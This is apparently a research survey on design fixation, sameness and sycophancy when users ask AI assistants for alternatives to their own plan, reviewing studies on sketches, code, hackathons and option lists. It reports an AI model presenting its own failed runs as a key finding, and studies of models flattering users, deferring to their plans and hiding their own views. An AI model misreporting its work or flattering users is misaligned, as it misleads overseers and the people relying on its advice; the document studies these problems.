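*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Instead of raising the limit and trying again, it presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

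In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees in a later round. Neither result measures design fixation, though. The model wasn't asked for several different solutions in the pilot experiment, and people with deadlines also often submit a first attempt. The pilot also doesn't show whether the model would have moved far from its first idea if asked for another.

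### From the assistant's ideas to the user's plan

A model's input includes text from both the user and the assistant, so whatever lets the assistant's early ideas influence its later ones should let the user's plan influence them too. But the two kinds of text enter the conversation in different ways.

If an assistant proposes an email and then a phone call, the email may have led to the phone call, or the model may tend to suggest messages anyway. These explanations are hard to separate because the assistant was already likely to produce its own first idea. A user can instead supply a plan the model would almost never produce, such as having schoolchildren collect overdue books. If the model's next options resemble that plan, its existing tendencies are a poor explanation for the similarity.

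The conversation also records who wrote what, and post-training may teach a model to treat the user's ideas differently from its own. The model might stay closer to a user's plan because the user evidently likes it, or to its own ideas if training has rewarded consistency with its earlier replies. A direct test would put the same plan, word for word, in either the user's message or an earlier assistant reply, and then ask for something different. None of the experiments in this section did that.

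The personas are the closest to outside text, since the model didn't write them. A one-sentence persona at the start lowered the slope by 14% to 24%, depending on the model, although most of the personas had nothing to do with fitness. But the prompt told the model to follow the persona, whereas the librarian wants the assistant to move away from the plan.

The follow-up with finished ideas may also be relevant, because a user's plan is usually finished too, with its channel and timing already chosen. If Deng and colleagues are right that complete ideas are harder to move away from than titles, then "we plan to text borrowers at nine in the evening on the due date" should cause more fixation than "reminders". Their experiment can't confirm this because it also changed the format.

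The request in MUTATE is the most similar, because the agent knows which solution is off limits and has to find another. But that agent also learns from the game when an attempt fails. The librarian hasn't sent any texts yet, so nothing in the conversation suggests that reminders won't work, and the assistant has one less reason to give them up.

The fitness sessions apply least well to the librarian's case. GPT-4o produced a wider range of ideas in one conversation than across ten, but it had up to nine earlier ideas to avoid, and each request was for a new one. An assistant with only one earlier plan to avoid can do so by changing very little. Claude's answer of detergent on the pipe is probably a better guide to what the librarian will get, because switching from a text to an email would also avoid the earlier plan with only a small change.

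## Fixation passed between user and assistant

The librarian can bring the text message back into the conversation when responding to the assistant's options. Suppose the assistant suggests an email, and the librarian replies, "Good, we'll text and email them. What else could we do?" The request now includes two reminders instead of one. If the assistant then suggests a phone call and the librarian adopts that too, the next request includes three. Each builds sensibly on what the other wrote, and neither brings up a return box.

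To pass from the user to the assistant and back, an idea has to get from the user's words into the assistant's options, then from those options into the user's work. Researchers have mostly observed these two steps separately.

### A dart launcher built to ChatGPT's instructions

*ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2025) reports on an October 2023 hackathon in which six teams of two had 48 hours to build a free-standing device that fires a foam dart as far as possible. Five teams were fifth-year mechanical engineering students. The sixth, two recent graduates, built whatever ChatGPT (mostly GPT-4) told them to build and described the results to it. In their opening prompt, they asked for as many concepts as possible and left every design decision to the model.

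ChatGPT first recommended a launcher powered by compressed air. When the team reported a broken pump and parts that didn't fit, it switched to a spring. The first working spring launcher fired the dart 5 metres, and changes such as added weight increased that to 12 metres. Further changes gained little or made things worse. ChatGPT responded by suggesting more testing, more tuning, practice, contingency plans and a more aerodynamic dart, which the rules forbade. It changed mechanism again only after the organisers had the team ask to test "one more of the original ideas". It then proposed elastic bands, which had been on its first list.

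Ege and colleagues call this design fixation, and the suggestions before that request were variants at best. But staying with the spring was defensible. The elastic launcher reached only 10 metres and didn't shoot straight, so the team went back to the spring launcher, which shot 14.8 metres in the final and took second place. One of the student teams also built two exploratory prototypes and then spent the rest of the hackathon refining its design.

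Giving up on compressed air was probably the worse decision. The winning team used it and reached nearly 38 metres, and the workshop had 3D printers that might have made the missing parts. ChatGPT dropped this promising mechanism after a single setback but kept another after it had stopped improving. It may have been following the user's latest message each time, changing the plan after a report of broken parts and continuing to tune the design after a report of small gains. Because the hackathon evidence comes from one conversation with an old model, it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

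The organisers saw a clearer case of a user's words steering the model while testing opening prompts. If they listed the workshop's machines, ChatGPT often fixated on the last one. It suggested 3D printing every prototype when the list ended with a 3D printer, and laser cutting them when it ended with a laser cutter. Ege and colleagues give no counts, but the order of a list doesn't indicate which machine suits the job, so this is hard to defend as good use of information. The organisers replaced the list with a general description of the workshop.

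The hackathon can't show whether people adopt an assistant's ideas by choice, because the two graduates had to obey it. They told the organisers they were embarrassed by some of the needlessly complicated things they were building. Their design used a motor to pull out the firing pin, which someone could have done by hand. A student team built the same motorised release. The students may have copied it, since the teams shared a workspace, or they may have thought of it themselves.

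### From the brief to the sketch

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with experience in visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, loving, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example robot with 14 features, which the researchers later looked for in the sketches. Twenty people worked without a tool, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney and decide for themselves what to do with its output.

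The fixation score was the share of the robot's 14 features that appeared in a sketch. Fluency was the number of sketches a person drew. Two raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar ideas, and a person's variety score was higher the more groups their sketches covered. A sketch's originality was the share of other participants who had drawn nothing in the same group. For instance, if 12 of the other 59 participants had a sketch in that group, the score was 1 − 12/59, or about 0.80.

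The table shows how probable it is, according to the researchers' statistical models, that each tool made the result worse than having no tool. (The article gives some of these figures as odds, which convert directly into probabilities.)

| Effect | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fixation score | 98% | Over 99% |
| Fewer sketches | 98% | 76% |
| Less variety | 92% | 86% |
| Lower originality | 80% | 97% |

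The fixation result is the strongest. The published estimates imply that a typical sketch contained about 24% of the robot's features without a tool, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. That is a rise from between three and four features to nearly five.

The other results are weaker than the article's abstract suggests. It reports that people who used AI had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. But the Midjourney group drew 92 of the 277 sketches, almost exactly a third, and the probability that Midjourney reduced the number at all is 76%. Any reduction seems to come from time spent on the tool, because it disappeared when the researchers accounted for drawing time. The drop in originality is more certain but tiny, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

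The experiment also doesn't show that Midjourney causes more fixation than an image search. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues say that it did, but the difference between 33% and 35% is far too small to establish this with 20 people in each group. Perhaps looking for pictures of any kind is enough to cause fixation, since someone who has just seen a robot may search for robots and will find them with either tool.

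To find out how the robot got into the sketches, the researchers examined the 117 prompts that people typed into Midjourney. Of these, 52 contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 67 contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Two thirds contained at least one of these words. Midjourney returned four images for each prompt, and 206 of the 468 images (44%) showed humanoid robots similar to the example. The researchers then gave fixation scores to the images each person saw just before drawing. Across 82 sketches, the image and sketch scores had a correlation of 0.56.

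It is uncertain whether the example started this chain, because the brief included the word "chatbot" and many people would picture a chatbot as a robot anyway. Jansson and Smith had a group that saw no example, but everyone in this experiment saw the robot. The experiment therefore measures what a tool adds to an example's influence, but not how many of the 206 robots were due to the example.

### What the correlation can show

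A correlation of 0.56 means that sketches with many of the robot's features tended to follow images with many of them. Copying the images would produce this pattern, and one participant described copying an image and then tweaking it. But each participant also wrote the prompt for the images. Someone who had already decided on a robot would type "robot", get images of robots and draw a robot, and might have drawn the same one without seeing the images.

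This explanation could account for the whole correlation. Suppose a person's initial idea has a correlation of $a$ with the score of the images and $b$ with the score of the sketch, while the images have no influence on the sketch. In a simple linear model, the images and sketches will still have a correlation of

$$r = a \times b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.75, $r$ is 0.56. The 82 sketches also came from at most 20 people, so a few people who each drew several robots in a row could account for much of the pattern.

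Access to Midjourney was assigned at random, so there is good evidence that it raised fixation scores. The images may have caused the increase, or typing an idea as a prompt may have made people commit to it. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by having everyone write a prompt and secretly giving half of them images generated from another person's prompt. If those participants' sketches resembled the substituted images, the images would clearly have influenced them.

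The fixation score can also miss people who fixate on the machine's idea instead of the example. One participant typed "goddess" and drew a woman's face, then two more that closely resembled Midjourney's images. These sketches shared little with the robot beyond features such as eyes and a mouth, so they scored low. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". The librarian would show it if they abandoned the text message and then worked out three versions of the assistant's return box.

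### When the assistant rewrites a user's idea

*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) studied text instead of pictures. GPT-4.1 worked from ideas that people had written themselves, whereas Midjourney's users did not need to give it a solution of their own. The researchers asked 486 people to find a new use for a car feature such as a camera or a speaker. Some wrote an idea of up to ten words, which GPT-4.1 then rewrote to make it more original and useful. For others, it suggested three alternative ideas and then ways to develop one of them. Another group got alternatives based on analogies and then had to answer questions about the one they chose.

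The researchers used embeddings to measure how far each idea was from the average of all the first ideas in its group. Rewriting reduced this distance by 0.09 and suggestions reduced it by 0.03, while questions increased it by 0.07. The researchers also read 20 of the conversations in which GPT-4.1 had rewritten an idea, and 90% of the participants had simply accepted the new version.

Accepting the rewrite was often reasonable, since experts from the car industry rated the rewritten ideas higher than ideas from people who had no help. The distances may partly reflect style, because a single model wrote all the new versions.

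Another problem with treating this as fixation is that the measure compares an idea with everyone else's first ideas, not with the person's own starting point. If GPT-4.1 turned an unusual idea into a common one, the person has moved away from their own idea, and their work now reflects the homogeneity of the model's output.

A second experiment, in which 640 people proposed products for students, confirmed only part of the result. A single rewrite again led to less varied ideas than questions did. But this time suggestions produced clearly more variety than rewriting, and when the rewriting was done in several steps, the ideas weren't significantly less varied than those from questions. How much the model's sameness reduces the variety of users' ideas therefore seems to depend on the task and on how much the user still has to do.

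### Programmers with and without Copilot

The task also mattered in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), a study of 20 student programmers. Each solved two problems with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, and two with no outside help or documentation. Half of the 80 solutions were for algorithmic tasks with time or memory limits, and half were for system design tasks, such as a calendar application that handles scheduling conflicts.

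The researchers discarded incorrect solutions and used a code embedding to compare the remaining solutions to each problem with one another. On algorithmic tasks, solutions written with Copilot were 44.9% closer together than those written without it (p = 0.005). On system design tasks they were 15% further apart, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.32), and the direction of the difference varied across the four problems.

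Saghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of reasonable approaches. A strict limit on running time rules out most of them, and Copilot tends to suggest the few standard algorithms that remain. This fits Jangra and Muresan's finding that models favour the approach that is more popular among people. A calendar application allows many more approaches, because the programmer has to decide what counts as a conflict and how to handle it. People may therefore give Copilot quite different instructions and get different programs back.

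The evidence for narrowing is weaker than 80 solutions might suggest, because only two of the four algorithmic problems had enough solutions in both conditions to compare. The published percentages imply that these two problems had 12 solutions without Copilot and eight with it, before the researchers removed the incorrect ones. For one problem, the figure with Copilot is the distance between just two programs. The result for system design is also uncertain, since a study this small could have missed moderate narrowing.

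The form of the solutions may have exaggerated the difference. Without Copilot, seven of the 40 solutions were plain descriptions or rough outlines, and only 19 ran without errors, compared with 35 with Copilot. Embeddings of a mixture of code and prose could vary more than embeddings of finished programs, even if the algorithms were the same. But if this fully explained the difference, the system design solutions should also have been more similar with Copilot, unless most of the unfinished work was on algorithmic tasks.

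Eight of the programmers mostly chose the approach themselves and had Copilot write the code, and they had the highest proportion of unique ideas (0.72). Three mostly left the approach to Copilot as well, and they had the lowest (0.42). The programmers chose how to work, though, so those who left more to Copilot may have had fewer ideas to begin with or found their problems harder.

Interviews suggest that some people had an idea of their own and lost it. One programmer admitted dropping a creative idea because it seemed like too much effort with Copilot available. Several found it harder to change a nearly finished solution than to accept it. Some started in a clear direction and ended up with something else without noticing where the change happened.

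If users can't tell whose idea it was, a researcher who sees only the finished work is unlikely to work it out. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) raises a similar attribution problem for studies in which people design an application by describing it to a generative system. In the library experiment, the librarians could write down their own ideas before they saw any options. The experimenter would then show the assistant either the librarian's own plan or a plan from another librarian, chosen at random, and compare the final proposal with both. If proposals ended up closer to whichever plan the assistant had seen, that plan would have influenced them through the assistant.

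## Strawman options and deference to the user's plan

A user can also keep their original plan because the other options are strawmen not worth choosing, like option E, the card suspension after one late return.

### Weak options that aren't strawmen

A strawman option is designed or described so badly that nobody would choose it, but many weak options are not strawmen. For example, return boxes at stations might cost a library ten times as much as text messages and bring back fewer books. If the assistant says so and also gives the boxes' advantages, they are an honest but inferior option, because a library with a grant to spend and many commuting borrowers might still want them.

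An option can be worse than another in every respect (economists call this being dominated) without being a strawman. If two companies sell the same texting service and one charges a penny more per message, nobody should choose the more expensive one, but nothing is wrong with its design. Option E, by contrast, isn't dominated by the text message, because it would probably bring back more books.

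Sometimes a strawman is a good option described unfairly, as when an assistant mentions only that return boxes cost money, attract vandals and need emptying. To check, the librarian can ask somebody else to write the best honest case for each weak option. The return boxes would then look worthwhile, but one-strike suspension would still be a bad idea.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

In the philosophy of argument, a straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position that is easier to attack than the real one. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified another form, called the weak man. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) distinguishes misrepresenting the strength of a particular argument from misrepresenting a whole debate by answering only a weak opponent.

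*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives an example in which a defender of local food argues that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less and supports nearby farms. A critic replies that the fuel saved on transport is tiny and dismisses the whole movement. The critic may be right about the fuel, but does not address the other reasons. The paper also describes the hollow man, a silly position invented and attributed to unnamed people.

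Lists of options can go wrong in the same ways. Mentioning only the drawbacks of return boxes is a straw man. Offering one-strike suspension as the only penalty is a weak man, because suspension after the third notice is a fairer version of the same idea. Software teams keep short records of their main decisions and the options they considered. The blog post *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)* (2023) describes something like a hollow man in these records, which it calls the "Dummy Alternative". In its example, a team chooses PostgreSQL, an existing database system, and the only alternative it lists is writing its own, with no mention of other existing systems.

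According to the blog post, the writer wants the preferred option to look good, but an assistant need not have that motive. *Don't Feed The Trolls* argues that using a weak argument becomes a fallacy when it closes the discussion too early or unfairly makes the other side look incompetent. An assistant that rejects one-strike suspension and then develops a fairer version has done no harm.

*The weak man*, a blog discussion of the fallacy, quotes a passage saying that it only works on people who don't know the better arguments. Users often ask for alternatives because they don't know any good ones, which makes them unusually vulnerable to the fallacy.

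The opposite distortion is the "iron man", a stronger version of someone's argument than the one they made. An assistant could do this to the librarian's plan by adding a renewal link and a choice of languages to the text message, while describing return boxes in a single line. The comparison would be unfair even if every statement about the boxes were true.

### Favouring the user's plan

One possible cause of strawman options is sycophancy, the tendency to favour what the user believes or has made. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and co-authors, who found that many chatbots reliably gave more positive feedback on things the user was invested in.

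Newer models still overpraise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compared the praise in each reply, $P$, with the praise warranted by the quality of the user's contribution and the user's apparent ability, $W$. The excess is

$$X = \max(0,\; P - W),$$

so an engineer who solves a simple sum warrants less praise than a five-year-old who does. Praise was excessive in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. For Claude, the figure was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. A plan for late books has no answer key either, so moral reasoning may be the better guide.

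However, people disagree about what counts as excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels (average kappa of 0.45). An assistant can also praise a plan without neglecting the alternatives, for example by calling the text message a great idea and then offering five other good options.

How users present a choice also affects whether models agree with it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing a job, and allowed only yes or no answers. Parikh asked about both options to cancel out each model's own preference. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" drew 24 points more agreement than the plain question, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. But many newer models agreed less when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", with agreement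 falling by 32 points for Claude Fable 5.

Parikh concludes that these models resist a particular wording rather than leading questions in general. "We plan to text borrowers" is closer to "I've settled on Luna", so it may well invite agreement. But a forced yes or no is very different from a list of six options.

Some of this deference may have little to do with the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. Models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user, but they gave more weight to an unsupported claim from the user than to one from a neutral third party. Telling the model that the user would see its answer made little difference.

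Shapira and colleagues describe factual sycophancy as giving a claim more weight than its evidence deserves. In a comparison that included both correct and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. A plan isn't true or false, so the result may not carry over to advice. If it does, an assistant might favour texting because the idea is in the conversation, and would favour a neighbouring library's plan nearly as much.

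A plan also implies a diagnosis, in this case that borrowers forget the due date. *XYEval* (2026), subtitled "Agents say yes to bad advice", tests AI agents with plausible but misleading suggestions from users about a problem's cause. An assistant that accepted the librarian's diagnosis would see little reason to recommend return boxes, even if it wasn't favouring the plan itself.

### The model's own opinion

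Another explanation for a one-sided list is that the assistant would have preferred texting anyway. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, separate this preference from the user's influence. They gave six models 220 questions with no correct answer, 50 of them about software, and first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, a user leaned one way or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. Two language models scored the replies from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had chosen. If $s_1$ is the score when the user leans towards that side and $s_2$ the score when the user leans away, then

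$$m = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2},$$

where $m$ is the influence of the model's own position and $d$ is the influence of the user's. Scores of 3 and 1 would give $m = 2$ and $d = 1$, so the model's opinion would have mattered more.

The models differed widely on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user ($m = 0.19$, $d = 2.75$), while for Grok 4.6 the two influences were about equal ($m = 1.52$, $d = 1.41$). Claude Sonnet 5 gave no verdict in about nine out of ten replies.

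Across all topics, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same side. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 preferred that a small team keep all its code in one repository. A user who leaned towards several repositories got a reply about why the case for them is weaker for small teams.

The user's own plan can therefore be the strawman. These results also make it hard to attribute a list of weak alternatives to sycophancy, because the assistant may itself think texting is best. It usually won't say so, since only 15% of the one-sidedly critical replies disclosed that the model had a view of its own. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because all six models argued either side at nearly full strength when asked. However, Pradhan and colleagues used one wording per type of request and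 kept reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so an assistant that reasons for longer might be fairer.

Asking the assistant whether the plan influenced it is unlikely to help. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that when a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged its influence in only 1% to 31% of cases.

### When the good options run out

The request itself can also produce strawmen. Asking for something different rules out the plan's mechanism, and if that mechanism is the best one, everything left is worse. Suppose a model would rate texting and email at 8 out of 10, automatic renewal at 7, return boxes at 6, extra copies at 5 and one-strike suspension at 2. Two different solutions would have an average rating of 6.5. Four would average 5, because the suspension has to fill the last place. (The blog post on design records asks teams to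 consider at least two options for every decision, which might encourage dummies when only one is serious.)

Required alternatives can still be good. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took moral dilemmas with two options and added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People preferred one of the additions to both original options 62.2% of the time when GPT-5 had written the additions, and 60.4% of the time when people had written them.

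This comparison somewhat favors GPT-5, because the researchers had discarded its unsuitable alternatives and the two groups of additions belonged to different dilemmas. A separate evaluation compared alternatives from several sources on the same dilemmas. GPT-5's options that changed the terms of the conflict won 67.7% of their comparisons overall, while people's won 23.7%. On feasibility alone, GPT-5 won 43.8% and people won 43.0%, so an option can evidently impress readers more without being easier to carry out.

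No user in these dilemmas had a favourite plan, and each dilemma needed only two additions, so the results are weak evidence about the fifth or sixth item on a list. GPT-4o gave many wrong answers in Ye and colleagues' mathematics test, which is consistent with the idea that requiring a different solution lowers quality, but the researchers didn't measure how often it would have failed if allowed to use any method.

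### Do weak options help the plan?

In the decoy effect, a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more appealing. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test, which Huber and co-authors introduced in 1982, and applies it to language models. A control group chooses between two comparable products. Another group also sees a decoy that is worse than the first product in every respect but not worse than the second in every respect. The decoy has worked if this group chooses the first product more often than the control group does.

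*Maximin Safety* (2015) describes an example in which people could keep $6 or trade it for a Cross pen. Adding an option that was clearly worse than the pen raised the share who chose the pen from 36% to 46%. The worse option can have this effect even when it is only a recent memory, so crossing a bad option off the list may not undo its influence.

Language models can also show this effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between two job candidates, they were more likely to hire one of them if a third was added who was worse than that candidate but not the other. Adding a candidate who was worse than both made little difference. An initial experiment found no effect when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer. Both models are old, and they were choosing from a list someone else had written. The result would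 matter to the librarian if the assistant wrote a list with a decoy in it and then had to recommend an option.

A weak option doesn't automatically help the user's plan. The table gives invented scores out of 10 to four solutions for the library.

| Option | Low cost | Books back on time |
|---|---|---|
| Text reminder (the user's plan) | 9 | 4 |
| Return boxes | 3 | 8 |
| Certificates for punctual borrowers | 8 | 2 |
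| Suspension after one late return | 2 | 7 |

The certificates are worse than the text on both counts but cheaper than the boxes, so they could act as a decoy for the text. The suspension is worse than the boxes on both counts but brings back more books than the text, so it could make the boxes more appealing. If the librarian also cared about goodwill, the pattern might change. The suspension could still help the plan by making it look as though the librarian had considered other approaches, but that differs from the effect in these experiments.

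### Swapping the plan and the alternative

It is plausible that AI assistants offer strawman options when users ask for alternatives, but no published study appears to have measured how often they do.

Two studies of software design records written by models come close to this subject, but neither addresses how fairly the models treat rejected options. Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Context Matters*, studies how the earlier decisions supplied to a model affect the quality of the records it writes. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) judges a model's records against those written by working architects, which could reward the model for reproducing the architects' dummy alternatives.

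*Syco-bench* includes a more direct test, which compares how much a model favours an idea when the prompt attributes it to the user and when the prompt attributes it to someone else. An experimenter could test for strawman options by extending this comparison to pairs of solutions.

The user plans to text borrowers in one set of conversations and to renew loans automatically (option C) in the other. Every prompt contains the same facts about the library, and the two plans are stated in one sentence each, of the same length. The assistant has to describe the user's plan and several different solutions in about 100 words each. The request names the other idea as one to include, because the assistant might otherwise leave it out of some lists.

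Judges then read one description at a time, without knowing whose plan it was. They score how well the assistant has developed the option, including who does the work and what could go wrong, and how well it has defended it. They also say whether a library could reasonably choose it, since low scores alone don't make an option a strawman. Suppose the average scores out of 10 are:

| User's plan | Score for texting | Score for automatic renewal |
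|---|---|---|
| Texting | 8 | 5 |
| Automatic renewal | 6 | 7 |

Each option scores two points higher when it is the user's plan, with texting rising from 6 to 8 and renewal from 5 to 7. Texting also scores one point higher than renewal when both have the same role. A librarian who saw only the first conversation would see a three-point gap and couldn't tell that two of those points came from which option was the user's plan.

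If the demand for a different solution were the only problem, it would matter much less which solution the user had proposed. A model that rates texting highly should still be able to describe it well when the user has proposed automatic renewal. The weak descriptions would mostly be of ideas the model rates poorly. The experimenter could identify those ideas in separate conversations by asking the model to choose between the solutions when no user has proposed either.

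Some conversations should attribute the plan to a neighbouring library, as in the proposed anchoring experiment. If the plan gains two points there too, its place in the prompt matters more than the user's ownership of it. People should do at least some of the judging. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, language models chose the added options 82.0% of the time when GPT-5 had written them and 41.0% of the time when people had. Human judges showed almost no such gap.

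The experimenter could take more pairs of solutions from Pradhan and colleagues' 50 software questions, since each already has two defensible answers. Some of the gains could be negative. When users asked for help thinking a question through, Claude Sonnet 5 criticised their position one-sidedly in 54% of its replies, so it might describe text reminders more harshly when they are the librarian's plan than when they are an alternative to it.

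## Ways to get different solutions

A librarian whose list is all reminders can try to reduce homogeneity by asking again, wording the request differently or using a model trained for variety. The librarian can also ban ideas that have already come up, to limit the influence of the assistant's own earlier options, or leave the text message out of the request, to limit the influence of the plan.

### Asking again

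Asking the same question in a new conversation is easy, but it may produce few different solutions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used problems with many correct answers that a program can tell apart, such as colouring a network so that neighbouring points differ. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of these colouring problems eight times each and was right all 1,024 times, but it gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, about 500 attempts found only one to four of them.

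In problems such as colouring a network, nothing favours one correct answer over another, yet the model still converged on one. Mixing answers from two models covered more solutions than either model alone, because they had converged on different ones. However, two colourings differ less than two mechanisms do, and few people would need the second one. Mixing may also work less well for advice, where models have shared reasons to favour obvious answers.

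Raising the temperature has mixed results. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 16 answers per problem from gpt-oss-120B. On an arithmetic puzzle, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the share of known kinds of solution the model found from 62% to 67%, but lowered accuracy from 93% to 90%. On a chemistry task, the same change cut the quality score from 0.44 to 0.25 and produced fewer clearly different molecules.

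The paper's method pauses the model partway through several solutions, estimates which answer each will reach, and continues those likely to reach different answers. It found 69% of the kinds of solution in the puzzle, with about 91% accuracy. But it needs access to the model's internal states, which users of a commercial assistant don't have.

### Wording the request differently

*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on 81 briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. It also used six versions of each brief, each with an added adjective that was traditional, atypical or surprising, and either positive or negative. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B answered everything three times.

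Two of the prompts simply asked for many creative solutions. Another 19 followed creativity methods that people use, including brainstorming, TRIZ (looking for a contradiction in the problem and trying to resolve it) and SCAMPER (a checklist of changes, such as substituting or combining parts). The researchers wrote the other four for language models, to rule out obvious categories. For example, a model might list ideas, sort them into categories, then look for ideas outside those categories.

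None of the briefs contains a user's solution, so the experiment concerns homogeneity and can't show whether any prompt weakens anchoring.

Each idea has two scores, both measured as distances between embeddings. Novelty is the distance from an idea to the nearest idea that the plain requests produced. Rarity is the distance to the nearest other idea that the same model gave for that brief under any of the 25 prompts. The table shows the plain requests and the most novel version of each method.

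| Prompt | Ideas per list | Novelty | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, two wordings | 24.2 and 19.2 | 0.468 and 0.474 | 0.237 and 0.235 |
| TRIZ | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.289 |
| Ruling out the obvious | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.294 |
| Future scenarios | 9.7 | 0.513 | 0.256 |
| Brainstorming | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.268 |
| C-K theory (works back and forth between concepts and knowledge) | 10.1 | 0.496 | 0.265 |
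| SCAMPER | 11.7 | 0.494 | 0.275 |
| Design thinking (starts from users' needs) | 14.1 | 0.477 | 0.245 |

TRIZ raised novelty by 15% over the average of the plain requests, and ruling out the obvious raised it by 11%. However, the novelty score puts the plain requests at a disadvantage because their own ideas make up the reference set. Rarity, which treats all the prompts alike, rose by 22% with TRIZ and 25% with ruling out the obvious.

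The result for ruling out obvious ideas is more convincing than the result for TRIZ, because the TRIZ prompt produced only nine ideas per list and so had fewer chances for near-repeats. The prompt that ruled out obvious ideas produced about as many ideas as a plain request.

Elaborate prompts didn't do better in general. Carichon and colleagues write that every method beat the plain requests, but one version of design thinking scored below both plain requests on novelty and rarity. They suspect that the models respond mainly to explicit words such as "wild" and "unconventional", whatever method the prompt uses. Two of their short prompts contain little besides such words. One invites wild, futuristic or playful directions, and the other asks the model to leave conventional categories of ideas.

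The five models' solutions were still similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Service briefs, which would include one for a library, drew the most conventional answers.

Nobody judged whether the ideas would work, so any loss in quality is unknown. A prompt that welcomes absurd ideas may well produce the trained eagle idea, which would score high on both measures.

### Asking for probabilities

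*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks for several responses at once, typically five, each with its probability. A stricter version accepts only responses with a probability below 0.10.

The method follows from their account of typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters still tended to score the more typical reply as more helpful. If $\alpha$ is the strength of this bias, the reward in preference tuning becomes

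$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. Among equally good answers, the tuned model then follows

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the untuned model chooses a reminder 60% of the time and a return box 40%. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, the exponent is 3, and the reminder's share rises to $0.6^3/(0.6^3+0.4^3)$, or 77%.

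A model asked for one answer therefore gives the most typical one. If asked for a distribution, it should give the most typical distribution, which can include varied answers. When the researchers asked for a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. But Claude 4 Sonnet, when asked for states with probabilities, gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the same distinction, as its title suggests.

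For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one text at a time, and the increase was larger for more capable models. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, and factual accuracy and safety did not decline in tests. However, quality fell when the model had to write too many candidates in one reply.

The librarian already asks for a list, so it is more relevant to compare the method with an ordinary list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report an advantage there too, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as an ordinary list, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the ordinary list covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and a list with probabilities covered 87.2%. With Llama 8B, the list with probabilities covered 93.8% and the ordinary list 92.4%. Much of the original gain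 may therefore come from requesting several answers together, which the librarian already does.

### Borrowing from another field

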